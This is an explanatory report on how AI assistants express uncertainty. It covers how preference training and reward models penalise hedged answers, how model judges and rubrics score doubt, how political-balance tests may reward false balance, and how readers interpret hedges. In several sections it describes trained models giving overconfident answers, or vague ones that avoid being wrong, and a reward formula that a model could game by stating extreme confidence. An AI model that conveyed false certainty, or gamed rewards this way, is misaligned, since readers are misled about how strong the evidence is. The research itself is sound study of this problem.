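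Small differences in wording like this occur in real products. Jarry asked Consensus the same question about taking acetaminophen (paracetamol) in pregnancy three times. Twice it answered that "some studies" had found no increased risk of low birth weight. The other time it attributed this to "large studies and systematic reviews", which is much more reassuring. The tool also displays a chart that counts how many papers support each answer, giving weak and strong studies the same weight. When the question was whether ivermectin can treat cancer, the chart leaned towards yes, while the text said there wasn't enough evidence in humans.

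Citing a systematic review doesn't always show how well a claim is supported. If a trial of 10,000 patients appeared after the review, the assistant should cite both and explain why the new trial might change the conclusion. A review of badly run trials can also give a precise but wrong result, so the assistant should report any low rating the reviewers gave the evidence.

When a claim is contested, a paper by one side can't represent the field. An answer about cuprate superconductors could cite a recent survey, such as Bathinda's, to show that the dispute exists, and then one paper for each main theory. When nobody knows whether a claim is true, the best source is a recent review that found the evidence insufficient.

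## How do human and automated raters score hedged answers?

An assistant will keep describing weak evidence accurately only if its training rewards such answers. No program can verify the answers to most open questions, so the reward depends on raters' judgment. Many raters score a hedged answer lower than an unhedged one that makes the same claim, and training can turn a mild preference for unhedged answers into a strong habit of giving them.

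### How a preference becomes a habit

Raters usually choose between two answers to the same question, and the reward model learns to score answers so that the difference between two scores predicts the choice. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, give the usual formula, the Bradley–Terry model:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*A − *r*B))

Here *r*A and *r*B are the scores of the two answers. Equal scores predict an even split.

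Suppose raters compare many pairs of answers about the migraine supplement. The answers in each pair are the same except that one says the supplement "relieves" migraine and the other says it "probably relieves" migraine. If raters pick the confident wording 60% of the time, the best-fitting gap between the scores is:

ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41

The reward model learns only from the raters' choices, so the gap favours confidence whether or not the trials justify it. Raters who checked the facts might instead pick the confident wording 80% of the time when the claim was right and 20% when it was wrong. The reward model could then learn a gap of 1.39 in favour of confidence for right answers and 1.39 against it for wrong ones, but only if it could distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

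The developer next trains the assistant to get high scores, with a penalty for moving away from its earlier behaviour. At the best trade-off between the two, training multiplies the odds of the confident wording by e^(0.41/*β*), where *β* is the weight of the penalty. If the assistant starts by using each wording half the time, a weight of 1 makes it use the confident wording 60% of the time, which is how often raters chose it. A weight of 0.1 raises that to about 98%, even though raters chose the hedge 40% of the time.

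### How often early assistants hedged

Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, looked for this pattern in nine models from the GPT, Llama 2 and Claude families. They asked 284 multiple-choice questions in 49 ways. With an ordinary prompt, only about 2% of the answers contained a hedge. Most, such as "The answer is A", expressed neither certainty nor doubt.

When most of the prompts asked for a certainty level or step-by-step reasoning, the models expressed certainty in 20% of answers and doubt in 14%. On average, 47% of the answers that expressed certainty were wrong, compared with 68% of the hedged ones and the 75% expected from guessing. The wording therefore gave some indication of accuracy, but even the answers that expressed certainty were right only slightly more than half the time.

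Zhou and colleagues showed 25 people questions about obscure capital cities and the opening words of an AI's reply, such as "I think it's". Without seeing the answer, they had to decide whether to rely on it or look it up. They relied on it nearly 90% of the time when the opening was confident or a plain statement, and looked it up about 90% of the time when the opening was hedged. An assistant that leaves out its doubts is therefore likely to sound certain.

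Three more groups of 25 played 50 rounds with feedback, gaining a point for relying on a right answer and losing one for relying on a wrong answer. In the first group, right answers were always worded confidently and wrong ones were always hedged, and people made the best choice 97% of the time. In the second, five of the first 20 answers were confident but wrong, and people made the best choice in only 86% of the later rounds, even though the wording had become reliable. The third group saw five right answers with needless hedges and recovered almost completely, to 98%. Zhou and colleagues excluded the worst-performing fifth of participants to screen out careless ones, which probably inflates all these figures.

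### Do human raters dislike hedges?

Zhou and colleagues compared models at different stages of training to find where the overconfidence came from. Models that had only learned to predict text used more hedges than expressions of certainty, and models trained on human preferences did the reverse. An open reward model gave plain statements an average score of 4.03, confident ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86. Given the gap between the plain and hedged averages, the Bradley–Terry formula predicts that raters would choose the plain answer more than 99% of the time.

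The raters' choices were much more balanced. In the datasets used to train that reward model, hedges appeared in 4.47% of the texts raters chose and 5.02% of the texts they rejected. Expressions of certainty were also slightly more common in rejected texts, so raters seem to have favoured plain wording over emphatic wording.

Zhou and colleagues conclude that people are biased against uncertainty, but the datasets alone can't establish this. The hedged answers may have been worse in other ways, as they were in the multiple-choice test, and raters who rejected them for being wrong would produce the same pattern as raters who disliked the hedging.

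Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, came closer to isolating the effect of tone. They told models to write either authoritatively or cautiously, then asked raters who hadn't seen those instructions to look for errors. The researchers then checked a sample of the answers themselves.

| Tone of answer | Answers in which raters found a factual error | Answers in which the authors found one |
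|---|---|---|
| Authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |

The authoritative answers had about twice as many factual errors, but raters reported fewer than a third as many, even though they had been told to check facts on Google or Wikipedia. The reported percentages are consistent with samples of only about 50 answers for each tone, so the true error rates are uncertain. Cautious answers also tended to be shorter, which left less room for mistakes.

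Ratings of overall quality correlated with assertiveness at 0.68 across all the answers, and refusing a reasonable request lowered an answer's quality score far more than a factual error did. A model trained on such scores would learn to risk a confident error rather than say "I don't know".

People can ignore tone when they are given the right answer. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) asked nine people to mark answers as correct or incorrect using reference answers. Their accuracy was 87.3% on plain answers and 87.0% on hedged ones. Raters may therefore rely on tone mainly when the content is hard to check, and contested and unknown claims are among the hardest.

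### Do model judges do better?

Developers increasingly use language models as raters because they are cheaper and faster than people. In the same 2024 test, five models were given the reference answers and asked to grade correct answers written by GPT-4, first without hedges and then with them, so a perfect judge would accept every answer both times.

| Judge | Correct answers accepted, no hedge | Correct answers accepted, with hedge |
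|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 95.0% | 47.8% |
| Llama 3 70B | 94.8% | 91.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 82.6% | 77.4% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 86.5% | 88.5% |
| GPT-4o | 92.7% | 73.7% |

GPT-4o, the newest of the OpenAI models, rejected about a quarter of correct answers that contained a hedge. GPT-4 Turbo was slightly more lenient towards hedged answers than unhedged ones, so not every model had this bias. Larger models were generally less affected.

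The bias could also reverse a comparison between assistants. With Llama 3 70B as the judge, GPT-4o's answers beat GPT-3.5 Turbo's 58.6% of the time. When the researchers added hedges only to GPT-4o's answers, that share fell to 22.8%. A model trained to express doubt could therefore drop in such a ranking without its answers becoming any less accurate.

These judges are more than two years old, and current ones may do better. But judges can also reward vagueness, so the problem wouldn't end if they stopped penalising hedges. Bharadwaj and colleagues compared specific answers with vague ones that touched on many points, such as saying that exercise "supports health" instead of explaining how it lowers the risk of diabetes. Reward models and model judges chose the vague version more often than people did, and the reward models' choices differed from the human majority's on more than half of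 these pairs.

A hedged answer can look like a vague one but gives the reader different information. "The supplement may reduce attacks, but the trials were small" is a specific claim with a reason to doubt it. "The supplement supports neurological wellness" includes no doubt and almost nothing that anyone could disprove. If raters mark down the hedged answer and reward the vague one, a model can avoid being wrong without including any warning that the evidence is weak.

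### Are newer reward models less biased?

Zhou and colleagues tested a weak reward model, so its severe penalty for hedges might have been unusual. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) retested it alongside four newer models, one of which led a major benchmark for reward models. They added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to some of the replies to questions with known answers.

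Fein and colleagues argue that a reward model should score a direct right answer highest, followed by a hedged right answer, a hedged wrong answer and a direct wrong answer. OpenAI ranks outcomes in the same order but also includes the option of not answering. All five models tended to score direct wrong answers above hedged wrong ones. When the right answer was hedged and the wrong one was not, the models' accuracy at picking the right one fell by an average of 22.6%. Newer reward models therefore still have the older model's problem, at least on questions with right answers.

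Fein and colleagues also tried a repair that needs no retraining. Before a reward model produces a score, it represents the answer as a long list of numbers, *h*. They averaged these lists for hedged answers and for direct ones, and took the difference as a direction, *p*, that represents hedging. They then removed that component from each new answer:

*h*new = *h* − *α* (*p* · *h*) *p*

When the strength *α* is 1, the score no longer depends on how far the answer lies in the hedging direction. The repair reduced the bias in every model, while average accuracy on a general benchmark stayed at 70.1%. The models also became more likely to favour a hedge on questions they had got wrong, but still favoured direct wording on those they had got right.

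A related test shows that such repairs can make a reward model worse. Fein and colleagues added "confidence: low", "medium" or "high" to answers and measured whether the reward models favoured higher confidence on questions they got right. Removing the confidence directions at full strength raised the correlation between favoured confidence and correctness from 0.18 to 0.39 in one model but cut it from 0.35 to 0.13 in another. Removing them at half strength left the second model's correlation at 0.35. In that model, the preference for high confidence was probably mixed up with information about which answers were right.

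Correcting one bias can also create another. Fein and colleagues found that some newer reward models, which had been trained not to favour long answers, favoured short wrong answers over long right ones. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that this is a general risk because reward models rely on several related clues to quality. If a developer removes the penalty for hedges but leaves the preference for vagueness, the assistant may increasingly give tentative, vague answers.

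### Teaching a reward model when confidence is warranted

Another approach is to make the reward for confidence depend on the quality of the answer. Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) showed the need for this in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*. They attached random confidence scores to identical answers, and reward models consistently favoured the version with the higher score, even when raters had rejected the answer.

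One of the paper's two remedies is to retrain the reward model on four versions of each pair of answers, so that it gives higher scores to high confidence on the answer that raters chose and to low confidence on the one they rejected. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, this reduced calibration error on school mathematics problems by 6.44 percentage points and raised accuracy by 2.73 points.

The other remedy changes the reward during training. The system removes the stated confidence *s* from the answer, scores the rest as *r*, and compares that score with a running average *m* of earlier ones:

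*R* = *r* + 2 × (*r* − *m*) × (*s* − 0.5)

Suppose the average score is 0.4.

| Score of the answer alone | Reward if the model states 20% | Reward if the model states 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (above average) | 0.64 | 1.48 |
| 0 (below average) | 0.24 | −0.32 |

Higher stated confidence now raises the reward for good answers and lowers it for bad ones. Both remedies lowered calibration error in the experiments without an answer key. However, unlike the squared-error reward, the second formula doesn't reward a model most for stating its actual confidence. The reward is linear in *s*, so a model maximizes it by stating 100% when its answer's expected quality is slightly above average and 0% when it is slightly below, never an intermediate value such as 60%.

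Neither remedy can correct raters' mistakes. If raters prefer a definite claim about cuprates to an accurate account of the dispute, both remedies would teach the model to state that claim with more confidence. They work best when raters reliably prefer accurate answers.

### Can a rubric reward the right kind of doubt?

A rubric avoids some of these problems because raters check each answer against specific criteria instead of choosing the better answer. Doctors wrote the criteria for HealthBench, OpenAI's test for medical conversations. According to *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025), each criterion is worth a positive or negative number of points, and a person or a model records whether the answer meets it. One of the test's themes is responding under uncertainty.

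A rubric of this kind for the migraine supplement might look like the one below. It compares three invented answers:

- A: "The supplement relieves migraine."
- B: "It may help some people. Ask your doctor before stopping any medicine."
- C: "Nobody knows yet. Three trials with 90 patients in total suggested a benefit, but it could be chance. Ask your doctor before stopping any medicine."

| Criterion | Points | A | B | C |
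|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explains that nobody has established whether it works | +5 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Gives the size of the trials | +3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Suggests asking a doctor before stopping a prescribed drug | +2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| States as a fact that it works | −6 | −6 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | −6 | 2 | 10 |

Under the rubric, C earns points for describing the state of the evidence, while B earns little for its general caution. A rater choosing only between A and B might well prefer A. Points for uncertainty are only part of a HealthBench total, which also includes points for things such as accuracy and following instructions. A model can therefore have a good overall score and still handle uncertainty badly, so a developer who wants to show that a model handles it well should report the uncertainty score separately.

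Not every rubric distinguishes B from C. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) includes instructions for automated raters to give 1 out of 5 to a confident, entirely wrong answer, 2 to an unconfident wrong one and 3 to "I don't know". This scale discourages bluffing, but raters need to know the right answer to apply it, and it gives no separate credit for reporting that experts disagree.

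*A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning* (2026) comes closer to grading how an answer conveys a claim's status. A generic hedge such as "please consult a doctor" gets 2 out of 5. Naming the source of the uncertainty, such as a missing chest X-ray, gets 3. To get full marks, an answer must separate established, probable, possible and unresolved conclusions, explain the main reasons for doubt, and either suggest a sensible next step or explain why nobody can resolve the question yet. The scale would still need a separate criterion for disagreement among specialists, because "unresolved" covers both contested and unknown claims.

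Whoever writes the criteria must also first decide what the evidence supports. *GAPS* (2025) criticises HealthBench's rubrics because they have no formal link to the strength of medical evidence and the doctors' reasons for the points are not transparent. It generates its own rubrics from clinical guidelines with a method based on GRADE, which makes the reasons easier to check.

*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) reports that the odds of disagreement among doctors applying a rubric were about two and a half times as high when a conversation lacked information that someone could have supplied. Genuine medical ambiguity made no measurable difference, which is a reason not to treat such disagreement as a sign that the medical question is contested. Most of the disagreement was specific to the individual case, and the features the study examined left about 97% of the variation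 unexplained.

*AcuityBench* (2026), a test of whether models recognise how urgently a patient needs care, uses agreement among doctors to separate clear cases from ambiguous ones. This is more reasonable than relying on agreement about whether an answer meets a criterion, because the doctors are judging the patient's situation. However, they might disagree about urgency because the description left out information such as the patient's temperature, rather than because medical opinion is divided. Asking them why they disagree would help to distinguish these causes.

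### What do tests of political balance reward?

Developers also use automated raters to check whether their models treat political views fairly. These tests can encourage a model to report real disagreements, but they can also encourage false balance if they include settled questions.

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test of about 500 questions on 100 topics. Each topic has five versions, from emotionally charged liberal wording to emotionally charged conservative wording. GPT-5 Thinking scores the answers for five kinds of bias:

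- dismissing the user's political viewpoint
- amplifying the user's political stance
- expressing political opinions as the model's own
- covering one side selectively
- refusing to answer without a good reason

Scores run from 0 to 1, and lower scores mean less bias. The older models scored as high as 0.138, and OpenAI reported that the GPT-5 models reduced bias by about 30%. Strongly worded liberal questions moved the models furthest from objectivity. OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses showed political bias, but that figure includes many conversations unrelated to politics, so it is a poor guide to how the model handles political questions.

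Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test with 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics. The requests in each pair come from opposing sides. For example, each might ask for an essay in favour of a different party's health policy. An automated rater checks whether the model gives both requests similar depth, engagement and strength of evidence, whether it acknowledges opposing views, and whether it refuses.

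On the first measure, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. Some models ran with their usual system prompts and others without, so small differences mean little. Opus 4.1 acknowledged opposing views most often, in 46% of its answers. Anthropic has continued this testing, and its June 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5 has a section on political bias and even-handedness.

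Giving credit for mentioning opposing views makes sense for a question such as whether euthanasia should be legal. But suppose a test asks a model to explain why vaccines cause autism and, in a separate request, why they don't. An accurate model can't offer equally strong evidence for both, so it would score lower on even-handedness. If it explained only that vaccines don't cause autism, it would also get no credit for opposing views. Adding "however, some researchers disagree" would earn that credit but make a settled claim sound contested.

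Both companies reduce this risk through their choice of topics. OpenAI took its topics from the main US parties' platforms and from cultural issues such as parenting, and Anthropic chose politically contentious topics, mostly from current US debates. Many of these questions depend on values, and several answers deserve consideration. But parties also dispute settled facts, and a topic such as energy policy can easily lead to a question about what causes global warming.

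OpenAI's scoring rules add some protection. One-sided coverage counts as bias only where "multiple, legitimate viewpoints exist", and correcting a user's facts does not in itself count as dismissing their viewpoint. The automated rater still has to decide which viewpoints are legitimate, guided by OpenAI's reference answers, so it could make the same mistakes about a claim's status as the model it is scoring.

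Anthropic wants Claude to represent several perspectives where there is no empirical or moral consensus, but the three scoring criteria it announced don't include that condition. The omission matters because some of the test's tasks ask "what research backs up" a position. If the research strongly favours one side, an accurate pair of answers should cite stronger evidence for that side.

Scores also depend on which model does the rating. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 agreed on even-handedness in 92% of cases, compared with 85% for human raters in a similar exercise. But Anthropic reports in its *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* that GPT-5 sometimes accepted pairs of answers that only called an issue complex and mentioned that people have different perspectives, while Claude marked such pairs down. A model rated by GPT-5 could therefore get credit for balance without explaining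 anyone's argument.

Like a training set, a test of balance needs some settled questions on which a model loses points for unnecessary balance. Anthropic's *Election safeguards update* describes a comparable test, which combines 300 harmful requests about elections with 300 legitimate ones so that a model can't do well by refusing everything.

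## How do readers interpret hedges?

Even if training preserves an assistant's hedges, they help only if readers understand them as intended. Psychologists have studied for decades how people interpret hedges in weather forecasts, medical advice and climate reports. Since about 2023, researchers have also tested how people interpret them in AI answers.

### How likely is "very likely"?

IPCC authors use "very likely" to mean a probability of at least 90%. In *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change*, Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009) asked 223 volunteers at the University of Illinois to read 13 sentences based on the panel's 2007 report and estimate the probability its authors had in mind. Some participants saw only the words, some could also open the IPCC's table of definitions, and the rest saw a numerical range beside each term.

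| Term | IPCC meaning | Median estimate, no range beside the term | Median estimate, range beside the term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | Over 90% | 86% | 90% |
| Likely | Over 66% | 67% | 70% |
| Unlikely | Under 33% | 33% | 24% |
| Very unlikely | Under 10% | 33% | 17% |

Readers varied widely around these medians. A quarter of the participants took "very likely" in a sentence about past temperatures to mean a probability below 70%, whereas IPCC authors use the term only for probabilities of at least 90%.

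Printing the range beside the term reduced the share of estimates outside the IPCC's definition from 53% to 41%. The table of definitions helped less, although participants could open it with one click. The test probably exaggerates the confusion over "unlikely" and "very unlikely", because three of the six sentences with those terms contained a second negative (for example, it is "very unlikely" that heat waves "will not continue" to become more frequent).

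Budescu later repeated the test with over 11,000 people in 24 countries. According to Fordham University, most participants took "very likely" to mean around 70%. Adding numbers again helped, and for the most extreme terms it doubled the share of interpretations that matched the IPCC's definitions.

Experts also disagree about what these words mean. In *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale*, 10 of 19 professional forecasters took "likely" to mean 50% or less when it described the chance of triggering an avalanche, and one put it at 8%. Some forecasters may consider even a 10% chance high when the result could be an avalanche, so "likely" may partly reflect how bad the outcome would be. Doctors could do the same when they describe a dangerous side effect as "likely".

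Official scales also define the same word differently. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* lists "likely" as 66–100% for the IPCC, 66–90% for the European Food Safety Authority and 60–90% for NATO. A language model learns from texts that follow each of these scales and from many more that follow none of them.

Models also use the words differently from people. In *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026) compiled people's numerical readings of 115 expressions from earlier studies. They then had GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.1 use such expressions in their answers, and checked whether the human readings predicted which answers were right. The readings did better than chance in seven of eight tests, but worse than chance for GPT-4o on a set of school mathematics problems.

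Duan and colleagues improved the predictions by giving each expression a new value based on how often a model's answers were right when it used that expression. This helps developers detect errors, but users don't know these values. For them, it would be better if a model with 70% confidence picked a phrase that most people take to mean about 70%.

### What people do with hedged AI answers

In September 2023, researchers asked 404 Americans eight yes-or-no medical questions and let them look up anything they liked. Most participants also saw answers from an AI search engine, four right and four wrong. One group saw the answers without hedges. In two other groups, half the answers began with a hedge, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems...") or impersonal ("There is uncertainty, but it seems...").

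| Group | Gave the same answer as the AI | Gave the right answer | Intention to trust the AI (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 58% | 74% | – |
| AI without hedges | 81% | 64% | 3.25 |
| AI with first-person hedges | 75% | 73% | 2.91 |
| AI with impersonal hedges | 78% | 68% | 3.36 |

The researchers assigned the hedges at random, so a hedge did not indicate whether an answer was wrong. The improvement in accuracy therefore probably came from extra checking. In the first-person group, people reported searching the internet themselves for 34% of the hedged answers and 23% of the others. Without any AI, they searched for 93% of the questions.

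Almost any warning is useful when an AI assistant is wrong half the time, but if it is right 95% of the time, random hedges would mostly waste users' time and might lead them to reject correct answers.

The results are also weaker evidence for first-person hedges than they appear. Only the group that saw first-person hedges differed significantly from the group without hedges in agreement and accuracy, but the two hedged groups did not differ significantly from each other on those measures. The researchers excluded 38% of responses, mainly to remove careless participants and bots.

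"I'm not sure" expresses the assistant's own uncertainty, while "there is uncertainty" suggests that nobody knows. All eight questions had established answers, so the impersonal hedge was misleading. The experiment didn't measure whether participants noticed this difference.

Small changes in the wording of a hedge can greatly change how often people rely on an answer. In the capital-city test by Zhou and colleagues, people relied on answers that began "I'm pretty sure it's" 52% of the time and on those that began "I'm quite sure it's" 92% of the time.

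### Why longer explanations mislead

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) compared models' internal confidence with people's confidence in the models' answers. They showed 301 Americans questions, each with a model's answer and explanation, and asked how likely the answer was to be right.

People who read the models' ordinary explanations could barely tell right answers from wrong ones. A right answer had a 59–60% chance of being rated higher than a wrong one, where guessing would give 50%. Using the models' internal probabilities instead raised this to 75–78%, so the probabilities contained information that the explanations didn't convey.

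On multiple-choice questions, people also overestimated how often the models were right. The researchers had picked questions on which the models' confidence varied widely, and the models got only 50–63% of them right. The same level of trust would be less of a mistake on everyday questions, which models usually answer correctly.

In a second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues had the models write that they were "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure", in explanations of three lengths (typically 115, 34 and 9 words for one model). People were more confident in an answer when the model expressed more certainty, but also when the explanation was longer, even though longer explanations didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. An assistant could therefore weaken its warning about the migraine supplement by adding three paragraphs on how the supplement might affect the brain.

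The researchers estimated the benefit of honest wording by keeping only the judgements in which the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence. People's confidence was much better calibrated in this subset. The result is a simulation, because no one used an assistant that worded every answer this way.

The matching didn't make participants' answers to the multiple-choice questions more accurate, probably because they had nothing better to rely on. When participants in those experiments rejected the model's answer, their own answer was right 33% of the time, while the rejected answer was right 39% of the time. Knowing that an answer is doubtful helps most when the user can check it.

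### Do more detailed warnings help?

A single hedge at the start of a long answer doesn't show which parts are doubtful. *U-Lens* (2026) points out that users with limited time still have to decide which uncertain parts matter for their task and what to do about them. An obvious remedy is to mark the uncertainty of each part separately.

*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) tested ways of marking uncertainty in AI answers in a large experiment and found drawbacks. Marking uncertainty on individual words or word fragments made people agree with the AI more often but did not help them detect its errors. Marking it on relations within the answer made people less likely to click links or search the web, and more likely to report relying on the AI. A single rating for the whole answer lowered people's confidence in their own final answers.

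These results seem to conflict with the medical experiment, where hedges led to more searching. One possible explanation is that "I'm not sure" gives users a reason to check and nothing to rely on instead, while a detailed display of uncertainty makes them think someone has already checked. Developers should therefore measure whether users catch more errors, not only whether they find the display helpful.

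Citations may make hedges more useful. In a preliminary study of AI answers with sources, hedges made people check the citations more often. The hedges also made people less likely to accept answers whose citations didn't match, but had little effect on whether they accepted the others.

### "Scientists believe" and "scientists know"

Wording can also change whether readers think a question has a factual answer. Across eight studies described in *Is it a fact?* (Bownds, 2024), Chuey and colleagues showed 2,785 people headlines such as "Tortoise breeders believe tortoises are becoming more popular pets." People rated claims introduced with "believe" as more a matter of opinion than the same claims introduced with "know" or stated without attribution. The verb had little consistent effect on whether they thought the claims were true.

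"Scientists believe that humans are warming the planet" could therefore mislead a reader who fully accepts the claim, by making it sound like a matter of opinion. The assistant can avoid this by stating the claim plainly or, if it wants to name its source, by describing the evidence, as in "measurements show". For cuprates, "some physicists believe that superexchange is the cause" is accurate about the physicists, but the assistant should add that experiments could settle the question. The eight studies used headlines, so the effect could be larger or smaller in a conversation with an assistant.

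### How broadly do people read general claims?

Leaving out a hedge also affects readers. "Statins reduce cardiovascular events" is what linguists call a generic, a general statement without a word such as "some" or "most". *Generics in science communication* (Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues, 2026) compared how different groups read such statements. The study presented each of 18 research findings as a generic, in the past tense, and with a hedge ("might" or "the study suggests"). It collected ratings on five-point scales from 192 laypeople and 240 people with postgraduate or professional degrees, plus 100 sets of ratings from ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1.

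Across all groups, readers rated findings as applying less broadly when they were written in the past tense (by 0.36 points) or hedged (by 0.30 points) than when they were written as generics. The table shows how each group's ratings of generics differed from laypeople's.

| Group | How broadly the finding applies | How credible it is |
|---|---|---|
| Psychologists | −0.32 | −0.22 |
| Biomedical researchers | −0.48 | −0.24 |
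| ChatGPT-5 | +0.25 | +1.05 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | +0.53 | +0.69 |

A researcher who writes a generic statement (one without a quantifier such as "some" or "most") may intend a narrower claim than the public will understand, and chatbots rate the statement as broader still. This could help explain why models leave out the limits of findings when they summarise papers, although a model's ratings don't show how it writes.

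Peters and colleagues also asked which wording best reports a typical positive result. Most people (64%) chose "this study suggests" and only 6% chose the generic. ChatGPT-5 chose the generic 52% of the time, often because it was direct and easy to understand, while DeepSeek mostly chose "this study suggests".

Participants rated past-tense findings slightly more credible than generics (by 0.05 points) and hedged findings slightly less credible (by 0.14). Many disliked "might" in particular, and one objected that such a claim "doesn't need any study at all". The credibility ratings combined "might" with "suggests", so they don't show how much each word contributed. Still, the results favour reporting what happened in the migraine trials over saying that the supplement "might help".

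### When a probability sounds like a dispute

A hedge about how likely something is can also change how much readers think experts agree. *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science*, by Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues, reports eight experiments with 4,150 people. In one of them, 802 UK residents read an IPCC projection about whether global warming would reach 3 °C and estimated how many of 100 scientists would agree with it.

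| Wording | Average estimate of scientists who agree |
|---|---|
| It is unlikely that warming will reach 3 °C | 42 |
| It is likely that warming will not reach 3 °C | 40 |
| There is a small probability that it will | 59 |
| There is a 10–33% probability that it will | 62 |

All four wordings describe roughly the same forecast, but the two that stressed what would not happen made scientists seem more divided. Readers' expectations probably explain part of this difference. Someone who expects 3 °C of warming may assume that most scientists would reject a statement that calls it unlikely. In another experiment, the difference disappeared for projections based on high emissions, which clashed less with what people expected.

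Juanchich and colleagues recommend positive phrases for outcomes that are unlikely but possible according to the evidence. These phrases would be a poor choice for claims that lack support. "There is a small probability that vaccines cause autism" would draw a parent's attention to a link that dozens of studies have failed to find. Juanchich and colleagues accept that "unlikely" can be useful for setting such claims aside, but "vaccines do not cause autism" is clearer.

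An assistant is probably safest stating the probability and the level of agreement separately. For example, "Specialists broadly agree that the chance is between 10% and 33%" leaves readers less to infer from word choice.

### Does admitting uncertainty cost trust?

Evidence from other kinds of text is mixed but mostly reassuring for developers who worry that users will abandon an assistant that admits doubt. Van der Bles and colleagues tested how stating uncertainty about numbers affects trust in five experiments published in 2020, with 5,780 people in total, including one on the BBC News website. People noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the numbers and the source fell only slightly, and mostly when the uncertainty was expressed in words rather than numbers.

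Juanchich and colleagues cite some studies suggesting that people who admit uncertainty seem less competent and others suggesting that they gain trust. One of the cited studies found that openness about the drawbacks of COVID-19 vaccines increased trust but decreased acceptance of the vaccines.

The medical experiment with AI answers also supports the distinction between trust and reliance. Hedges had no significant effect on how trustworthy people thought the system was. First-person hedges made people less willing to rely on it, which was reasonable because half of its answers were wrong. A developer who counts every drop in reliance as a loss of trust would penalise hedges even when they reduce reliance on an inaccurate system.

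In a study of 156 people playing a word-guessing game, an assistant that expressed medium uncertainty earned more trust than one that expressed high or low uncertainty, regardless of how accurate it was. A developer who optimises only for trust could therefore end up with an assistant that always sounds moderately unsure.

Readers' existing views also matter. In *Countering climate misinformation with large language models* (Wang, 2026), American adults used ChatGPT to evaluate claims about climate change, then rated the credibility of the claims and of ChatGPT's answers. The ratings depended mainly on the person and were higher among people who accepted the scientific consensus, followed the issue of climate change, already knew ChatGPT or were younger.

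Once Wang accounted for these differences, answers with a more positive tone and richer content also seemed more credible to users, while references to authorities were associated with slightly less extreme attitudes to climate change. These are correlations, and users who asked better questions may have got richer answers. But the link between richness and credibility resembles the length effect Steyvers and colleagues found, and neither finding is evidence that people were recognising accurate answers.

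None of these studies tracked people's use of a hedging assistant over several months. Over months of use, confident errors could damage trust more than hedges do. In Zhou and colleagues' 50-round game, people adjusted well after needless hedges but less well after confident mistakes.

### Words, numbers, ranges or labels?

Reader studies have tested some ways of expressing uncertainty on AI answers and others only on human texts.

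| Format | Example | Tested on |
|---|---|---|
| Words alone | "I'm not sure, but..." | AI answers and other texts |
| Words with a numerical range | "Very likely (over 90%)" | Climate reports |
| A numerical range alone | "A 10–33% probability" | Climate projections |
| Marks on parts of an answer | Highlighting doubtful words | AI answers |
| Fixed labels of status | "Contested" | None of the experiments described here |

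Words like "likely" are easy to read, but different readers attach different probabilities to them. In the 2009 test by Budescu and colleagues, 64% of the participants who saw such terms without numerical ranges gave estimates that put some of them in the wrong order. Showing ranges beside the terms cut that share to 50%. Ranges also brought readers' interpretations closer to the intended meaning in 24 countries, so they would probably help in AI answers too. OpenAI's preference for words unless a user asks for percentages therefore makes sense in casual conversation but is harder to defend for medical or financial advice.

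Readers also respond to how wide a range is. When Budescu and colleagues replaced the IPCC's ranges with narrower ones, the spread of probabilities that a typical reader considered consistent with "very likely" fell from 23 to 11 percentage points. Narrower ranges are useful if the evidence justifies them but otherwise mislead readers. Research cited by Juanchich and colleagues found that people see climate predictions with wide ranges as less certain, even though a wide range is more likely to include the true value.

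Readers can't tell from a number alone whether it refers to the model's confidence or to agreement among specialists. A label such as "contested" would be clearer, but readers might take it to mean that the evidence is evenly balanced or that the question is a matter of opinion.

A developer could test how readers interpret hedges with a fairly simple experiment. Four groups would read about the theory that superexchange explains superconductivity in cuprates, presented with either the word "probably", a percentage, the label "contested", or a sentence explaining that physicists disagree. Each group would then estimate how likely the theory is to be true, how many physicists accept it, and whether the question is settled. Similar questions about vaccines and the migraine supplement would show whether readers can distinguish contested claims from settled and unknown ones.

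## When does presenting both sides mislead?

An answer that treats a strong view and a weak one alike can mislead readers about how far specialists agree, even if every hedge in it is well chosen. For example, "Some researchers think vaccines cause autism, while others disagree" is literally true, because a few researchers do think so. But a reader who knows nothing else about the subject will probably conclude that the question is open.

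False balance means making two conflicting views of the same claim look comparably credible when the evidence clearly supports one better than the other. A writer can do this unintentionally. The table compares false balance with three legitimate kinds of writing that can look similar.

| Kind of writing | Example | Why it is or isn't false balance |
|---|---|---|
| Covering a real dispute | "Physicists disagree about what causes superconductivity in cuprates. Leading proposals include magnetic fluctuations and superexchange." | Not false balance: serious evidence supports both proposals |
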